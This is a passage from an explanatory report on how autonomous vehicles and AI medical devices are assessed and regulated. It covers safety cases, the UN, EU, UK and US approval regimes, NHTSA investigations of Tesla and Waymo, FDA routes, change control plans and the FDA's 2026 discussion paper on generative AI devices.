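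The test evidence is weaker than it looks. Half of Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is about 1.9. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 1.9 would take about 1.6 million driverless miles without an injury crash. The company has only a million test miles, and safety drivers may have prevented crashes during those, so its claim depends mostly on the simulations.

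The weakest part of the argument is probably the list of situations used for those simulations, which the company also used to decide what the training data should contain. If nobody thought of a school bus stopped on the far side of the road, the data will seem complete without one, and the network will pass every test without being tested on one. Two of the five steps then omit the same situation, although they seem to support each other.

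### What the standards add

Three standards deal with different parts of this problem. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. It contains long lists of prompts to help developers notice what they have left out and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also choose measurements that would show when an assumption in the case is no longer true. For example, the robotaxi company might track how often its cars meet road users that were missing from its scenarios.

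ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to show a lorry against a low sun. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the ones they know about, and search for ones they don't. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to set safety requirements for a trained component, manage its data and gather evidence about it. None of the three standards sets a maximum crash rate, so a developer that follows them all may still have to justify its own figure.

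In 2023 Waymo published its approach to making the safety case that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company groups hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's equipment, its driving or the running of a service, and sets acceptance criteria for each group. It published the method and many supporting papers, but not the complete case. Waymo has also reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited its safety-case programme. Such an audit can show that a company follows a sound procedure, but this is weaker evidence than an outsider reaching the same conclusion from the same data.

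### The company writes its own argument

Critics object that a developer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. They can point to the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the manufacturer's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

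Defenders reply that nobody outside the company knows the system well enough to write the argument. Developers could train for a fixed government test. A written argument at least gives an assessor specific claims to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them.

This is a good reply if the assessor is independent, sees the evidence and can refuse approval, but a weak one if the company picks what to show. For the robotaxis, I would want the assessor to write some scenarios before seeing the company's list, because that most directly tests the weakest part of the company's safety case.

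### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 put the safety case at the centre of approval. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the product's life. This system is subject to audit, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulator and other test methods are credible. It then submits a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. After release, it must monitor its vehicles and report serious occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

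Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they may choose scenarios after reading the safety claims, including scenarios at or beyond the system's limits of use. If the system contributes to a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show that it has addressed it before approval. This partly answers the objection that companies write their own safety arguments.

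The main duties listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) include nothing specific to training data. An authority could still ask about the data, because the safety case must support its claims with evidence. The draft guidance does cover test participants, who should resemble the system's likely users and not all be engineers. Under a similar rule for training demonstrations, the manufacturer would report who the drivers were and how it looked for bad habits they shared.

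The working group has put several subjects on its list for later, including remote assistance, system updates and improvements to the safety-case requirements themselves.

The rules are two legal instruments with different effects. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Parties that voted for it must consider adopting it into their own law, but the regulation doesn't bind carmakers by itself.

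UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United States is not a party. As of November 2026, Regulation 185 was still a draft. Under the United Nations notice of 30 July, it becomes law when the six-month objection period ends, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. It will not apply in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

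### Approval before sale in Europe

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to EUR-Lex, they cover safety management, traffic scenarios, virtual test results and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026.

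Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so it took a different approval route. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help a driver who remains responsible. Tesla had said beforehand that it would also use Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law for features that existing rules did not cover. That article lets one country provisionally approve new technology for its own roads while the EU decides whether to authorize it more widely. Popa reported in September that an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

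The Dutch authority kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. An outside body examined the system before customers used it, which is more than American law requires, but other road users can't find out what persuaded it to approve the system. Like Tesla's crash figures, the approval covers the software and an attentive driver together.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a separate authorization scheme for self-driving vehicles, though the scheme was not yet fully in force in 2026. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorized vehicle drives, and it can be a crime for the company to withhold or misstate safety information. This offence matters more under a safety-case system than under fixed tests, because the authority relies more on what the company tells it.

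### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies or vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). It investigates possible defects afterwards and can seek a recall. The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car can meet them all and still drive badly.

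Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows that the government's examination can begin as late as the day a vehicle enters commercial service. Tesla certified the cars itself and began commercial service with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine Tesla's technical data and how much the company relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply.

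States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The department can suspend permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a woman. Level 2 systems don't need these permits, so Tesla's customers can use its supervised driving software in California without them.

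Congress has considered moving closer to the UN approach. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require developers to prepare safety cases for automated driving systems. The government could request these safety cases, which is a weaker check than having to accept them before release. The bill would also let a manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500. The US representative at the UN talks announced plans to publish the draft global regulation for public comment.

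### Tesla's traffic violations

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if it finds signs of a serious defect. Its investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's software began as a preliminary evaluation in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists the original 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA is examining whether the cars do this too suddenly for a supervising driver to stop them.

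By December the agency was investigating 62 complaints, and it later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day (Asianet Newsable, *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*, 2026). The records came from keyword searches, which Tesla said return many items unrelated to violations.

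NHTSA's opening document doesn't identify imitation as the cause. Some cars apparently stopped fully at a red light and then drove on, and several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. A habit copied from drivers would probably appear at many junctions, so the cluster is more likely due to something about that junction, such as signals that are easy to misread. But causal confusion could also produce this pattern. A network might have learned to set off when the cars in the next lane do, which would make it go too early at a junction where that lane gets its green light first. Investigators could test this by replaying the scene with the neighbouring cars removed.

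### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other main investigation of Tesla's software began in October 2024 and has gone further, becoming an engineering analysis in March 2026. The software allegedly fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and fails to warn the driver in time. The agency has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

Tesla has developed an update to the system that detects poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also reviewed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

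The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for test results in fog, smoke and glare, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". (Tesla began removing radar from its sensing system in 2021.)

Nobody has shown that imitating human drivers caused these crashes, and the alleged defect is in sensing and warning. Training on better drivers wouldn't help much if the cameras couldn't detect the car ahead. It might improve how the software drives once it detects poor visibility, because people often drive too fast in fog.

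### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car that had stopped for a bus could drive on to get out of its way.

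Waymo had finished updating all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), but the violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo car failed to stop fully while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

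Another incident, on 12 January, had a human cause. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The car was right to stop and request help, so a safety case has to cover the remote assistants as well as the network. This is one of the subjects the UN working group has left for later.

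In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo blames a designed feature, and nobody has shown that its cars learned to pass buses from people. They could have, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, but as with rolling stops, the resemblance doesn't establish the cause. The same caution applies to a petition that NHTSA began evaluating in October 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes. Speeding is an obvious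 habit to pick up from drivers, but a wrong speed limit in a map would look the same to a bystander.

### Reassessing software after an update

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. If a developer changes one line of an ordinary program, engineers can often work out which functions the change affects, but retraining a network to fix a fault can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations unrelated to that fault.

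An update to a driving network can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones, which engineers call regressions. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new version fails 40, including 25 that the old version passed. The developer has fixed 35 faults and introduced 25. Whether the update is safe depends on what the new faults are. Ten fewer failures would not justify an update that made cars brake late for cyclists. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how it defines and measures regressions, a term that appears frequently in the company's internal documents.

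In countries that approve vehicles in advance, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. They must work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, seek an extension or a new approval. It is hard to decide when a retrained network should need further approval. Requiring full approval for every update may delay a fix for a dangerous fault by months, but if the manufacturer decides alone, the approved system can gradually turn into a different one.

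American manufacturers don't need permission to release an update, even when it repairs a safety defect. This let Waymo update its whole fleet before it filed the recall. It also meant that NHTSA's formal inquiry into whether the repair worked came almost a year later.

### What redacted crash reports hide

Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to NHTSA, but they can ask the agency to keep parts of the reports confidential. Popa describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane. Driver assistance was engaged in both crashes, according to the reports. Tesla had blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and the field about where the system was meant to operate.

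Without a description of what happened, outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped the car by mistake, stopped it because the driver was unresponsive, or did something else. They also need the software version to tell whether a later update dealt with the problem. A car outside its intended operating area raises different questions from one that failed inside it.

More such reports have appeared since. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey whose report was similarly redacted, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three others. As both headlines suggest, the public often can't tell which of Tesla's two systems was driving. The crash in Katy also showed that a system can be engaged without being at fault.

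The secrecy extends to the investigations. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the poor-visibility case were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA can see more than the public, but it believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of limits in how the company labelled its internal data.

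Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a crash could reveal how their software works. A version number seems much less useful to a competitor. If Tesla published the software version involved in each crash and the miles driven on each version, outsiders could at least check whether crashes became rarer after an update.

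## How diagnostic systems are approved

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a developer of software that reads medical images generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA's review depends on the product's intended use, meaning what the developer claims it is for. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that software is a medical device under federal law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, which usually excludes scheduling and billing software. A developer also needs different evidence to claim that a product can refer patients without a clinician than to claim that it helps an ophthalmologist read photographs.

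Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA published new guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance also describes when the FDA may use enforcement discretion, which means choosing not to enforce the rules against certain products.

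The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so such software is still regulated as a device even if a radiologist makes every decision. That seems sensible, because people who can check a recommendation may not do so. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they had the mammograms in front of them.

### Two readers and their routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. A Class II device usually needs clearance through a 510(k) submission, in which the developer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Class III devices need full approval, which requires their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. If a new kind of device has no predicate but poses low or moderate risk, its developer can use the De Novo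 route. The FDA then creates a category for the device, and later products can use it as their predicate.

IDx-DR, the autonomous retinal reader, took the De Novo route because no authorised device diagnosed diabetic eye disease without a clinician. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 based on the 900-patient study described earlier. The agency put the device in Class II and wrote special controls, which are conditions that every later device of this type must meet. They include clinical performance data, evidence that clinic staff can operate the device, and a protocol for judging which technical changes could affect safety. In 2020 a competitor, EyeArt, was cleared with IDx-DR as its predicate and its own prospective study as supporting evidence.

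OsteoDetect marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays for a clinician to check. It also went through the De Novo route, in May 2018, but its studies used only stored cases. Its developer, Imagen, tested the software alone on 1,000 images against a reference standard set by three hand surgeons. In a reader study, 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, and their sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80% when they used it. Two years later, Imagen got clearance for FractureDetect, which covers about a dozen parts of the skeleton, using OsteoDetect as the predicate.

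Comparing a new device with a predicate saves developers from repeating work, but small losses in performance can accumulate. If each new device can be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate without anybody noticing, then after five successive clearances the newest device could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Special controls reduce this risk only if they require enough evidence to detect a small loss.

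### What the public can check

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and most of them process medical images. The agency normally publishes a summary for each device, and the developer writes it for a 510(k). Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 of these devices in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. The summaries omitted the study design for 323 devices and the size of the training data for 368. Six devices had data from randomised trials and 53 had data from prospective studies.

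These figures describe what developers disclosed, and the FDA may have seen more. But according to Medical Device Network, the agency has acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

Public information about training labels is especially scarce. For OsteoDetect, the best account of Imagen's approach is a 2018 scientific paper in which the company's researchers describe having 18 orthopaedic surgeons label the training images. Most developers publish nothing comparable. A hospital can therefore often find out who decided the correct answers for the test but not who labelled the training data, so it can't check whether the two groups tend to make the same mistakes.

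### Change control plans

A developer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The plan describes the changes the developer intends to make and how it will make and test each one, and includes an assessment of the risks. If an update fits the plan and passes its tests, the developer can release it without a new submission.

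The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from 2025. The plans suit a system that stays fixed between updates. A system that keeps learning from each patient is harder to assess, and Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, notes that the FDA had authorised no such systems as of November 2024.

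### Retraining on corrected errors

Suppose specialists find that the retinal network overlooks a faint swelling. They correct the labels on 2,000 training photographs, and the developer retrains the network on them. The plan requires a test on 1,500 photographs never used for training, 500 from patients with disease and 1,000 from healthy people. For both sensitivity and specificity, the developer calculates the change from the old version to the new one and its 95% interval. If the lower end of either interval is more than two percentage points below zero, the developer must reject the update.

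Both versions read the same photographs, so only the cases on which they differ matter. If the new version is right and the old one wrong in *b* cases out of *n*, and the reverse is true in *c* cases, the change and its interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Among patients with the disease, the new version catches 25 whom the old one missed and misses 15 whom the old one caught. Among healthy people, it clears 20 whom the old one flagged and flags 35 whom the old one cleared. The top half of the table shows that the update fails on specificity.

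| | Old version | New version | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, original labels | 450 of 500 | 460 of 500 | +2.0 (−0.5 to +4.5) |
| Specificity, original labels | 900 of 1,000 | 885 of 1,000 | −1.5 (−3.0 to 0.0) |
| Sensitivity, corrected labels | 450 of 512 | 472 of 512 | +4.3 (+1.6 to +7.0) |
| Specificity, corrected labels | 888 of 988 | 885 of 988 | −0.3 (−1.6 to +1.0) |

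But the people who labelled the test photographs may have overlooked the same swelling. Suppose 12 of the 35 "healthy" people the update flagged actually have it. Once the specialists correct those labels, the update passes both tests. With the original labels, the developer would have rejected the update partly because it detected the disease it was retrained to find.

The plan should specify in advance how specialists will re-read the test photographs, because correcting a test after seeing the result is an obvious way to cheat. They should re-read all 1,500 without knowing either version's answers. If they checked only the 35 new flags, every correction would favour the new version.

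A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries ten bad updates has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and so does reserving a second set of photographs for the final check. Because a fixed set can't include photographs from cameras that clinics bought after it was assembled, the developer should also test on recent photographs.

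### The August 2026 discussion paper

These methods work best when a device has a narrow task and a short list of possible answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. On its page for the paper, the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

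A model that drafts radiology reports or interviews patients can receive almost any input, and it may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by what the software does and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. In order of increasing autonomy, the software may give information, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department carries a lot, even though the software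 only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction doesn't make it less directive under this scheme. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions to the patient. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a harm, and so would failing to send someone who needed to go. Covington notes that the paper doesn't explain how these levels of risk relate to Classes I to III or how much evidence each would require.

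### An examination, then supervised practice

The paper describes a competency assessment, inspired by how physicians qualify, for gathering evidence before a device is sold. It begins with benchmarking, which tests the finished product on large sets of cases without patients. The FDA lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, staying within the intended use, calculating doses and performing consistently across groups of patients. Another element, information gathering, includes checking whether the system settles on a diagnosis too early, which would detect this fault in the interviewing system that keeps asking a patient with chest pain about food. Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the device's sponsor and the underlying model's developer.

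Clinical confirmation comes next. It can involve stored real cases, silent trials, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or prospective studies. The FDA wouldn't require a prospective study for every device.

Many generated answers have no single correct version, so the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The choice could determine the result because a panel's vote can be more accurate than any of its members, as it was for the retinal specialists in Krause and colleagues' study.

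The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The paper also raises the problem of devices that rely on another company's model, which may change without warning. A change control plan might cover such updates, but only if the device maker learns about them in time to test them.

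Sources disagree about whether any regulated device already uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that none on the market does so "in a regulated way", but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc converses through a language model but makes decisions by a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. Both accounts could be right if UpDoc wasn't yet on sale or if MedTech Dive doesn't count the conversational part. Mondaq reports that two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation gives developers more contact with the FDA during review but doesn't permit them to sell the tools.

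### Replies to the FDA

The FDA had received a great deal of conflicting advice by the time comments closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports judging risk by activity and consequence. It objects to the idea of general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate. It also wants the FDA to publish worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products at different levels of risk. It opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is considering this because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong, which seems a good reason unless a clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it.

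The disagreement over competency may be smaller than it sounds, since the ten elements include several tasks the Chamber names. The difference is what a good result would allow a company to claim. A score for recognising heart attacks supports a claim about that task, but a certificate of competence might encourage a hospital to use the system for anything.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, strongly supports shifting the collection of evidence to after sale. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also pay less before they had any revenue. But monitoring finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them, and missed diagnoses take a long time to discover.

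Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA will go far in this direction, because existing guidance already allows the trade and the agency has rarely made it. Lenz also considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation new names for familiar kinds of testing. A more serious complaint is that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should decide what counts as passing.

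On 13 October, the American Medical Association published its own non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the framework, a system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

None of this has yet produced new rules. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices in general. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* gives 1 December as the deadline for comments.

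### What an examination shows about a physician

A medical examination covers a small sample of what a physician needs to know. Examiners can generalise from the results because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can work out a dose for a patient with failing kidneys will almost certainly notice that an X-ray belongs to a different patient. Candidates have also spent years working on wards under supervision. Nobody has established that a model's abilities are correlated in the same way, so a model that works out the dose correctly might still fail to detect that the X-ray is from the wrong patient.

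A model may have read the exam questions and answers during training, in which case it can answer without the reasoning or knowledge that a person seeing them for the first time would need. The FDA acknowledges this problem with public benchmarks in its paper. New questions kept secret from developers would help, but a model could still do well by recognising the style of exam questions, which present the relevant facts more neatly than patients do.

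Patients' safety also depends much on what happens after a doctor passes an examination. A newly qualified doctor who feels unsure can call a senior colleague, and she risks her licence if she doesn't. The FDA's benchmarks would test whether a model defers when it should, but the model faces no penalty if it doesn't. Its fluency can hide this difference from users. RAPS reports that Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo warned at an earlier FDA meeting that human-like answers give users an impression of real intelligence, whether or not it is there.

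In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person. Testers can give it 10,000 cases, repeat each one in different words, and rerun the whole examination after every update. This lets them measure directly many things that medical examiners have to infer. But even a large benchmark may include only a few cases of a rare emergency. Testers can't safely assume that skill at common cases carries over to rare ones, so they need enough cases of each dangerous condition.

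### The European Union

Europe's current medical device law has applied since May 2021. It puts software that informs diagnosis in at least Class IIa, and in a higher class if an error could cause serious harm or death. Before a device in any of these classes can be sold, it must be assessed by a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The law requires clinical evidence and reliable performance, but sets no detailed rules for training data.

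The AI Act adds such rules for AI devices that need a notified body. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers have to look for biases and document how people labelled the data. These rules come much closer than American law to requiring developers to say who taught the system. But a developer can show that labels are free of errors only by comparing them with a better reference, and for the retinal network that reference might be another panel that makes the same mistakes.

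The Act also requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the developer must help them guard against automation bias. An autonomous system could comply without a clinician confirming every reading if someone monitored it and could intervene.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. They may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply directly. The Act has its own version of a change control plan for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

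### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces device regulations from 2002, which are based on older European law. Under these regulations, much diagnostic software falls into Class I, so its manufacturer can declare that it complies without an outside assessment. The government has planned to move more of this software into higher classes. Britain accepts many devices that have met European requirements, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

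The British regulations require devices to be safe and perform as intended, but contain no specific duties on training data or human oversight. The MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator published non-binding joint principles on both subjects in 2021. The principles call for representative data, test sets independent of the training data, and attention to how clinicians and software perform together. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter legal duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.
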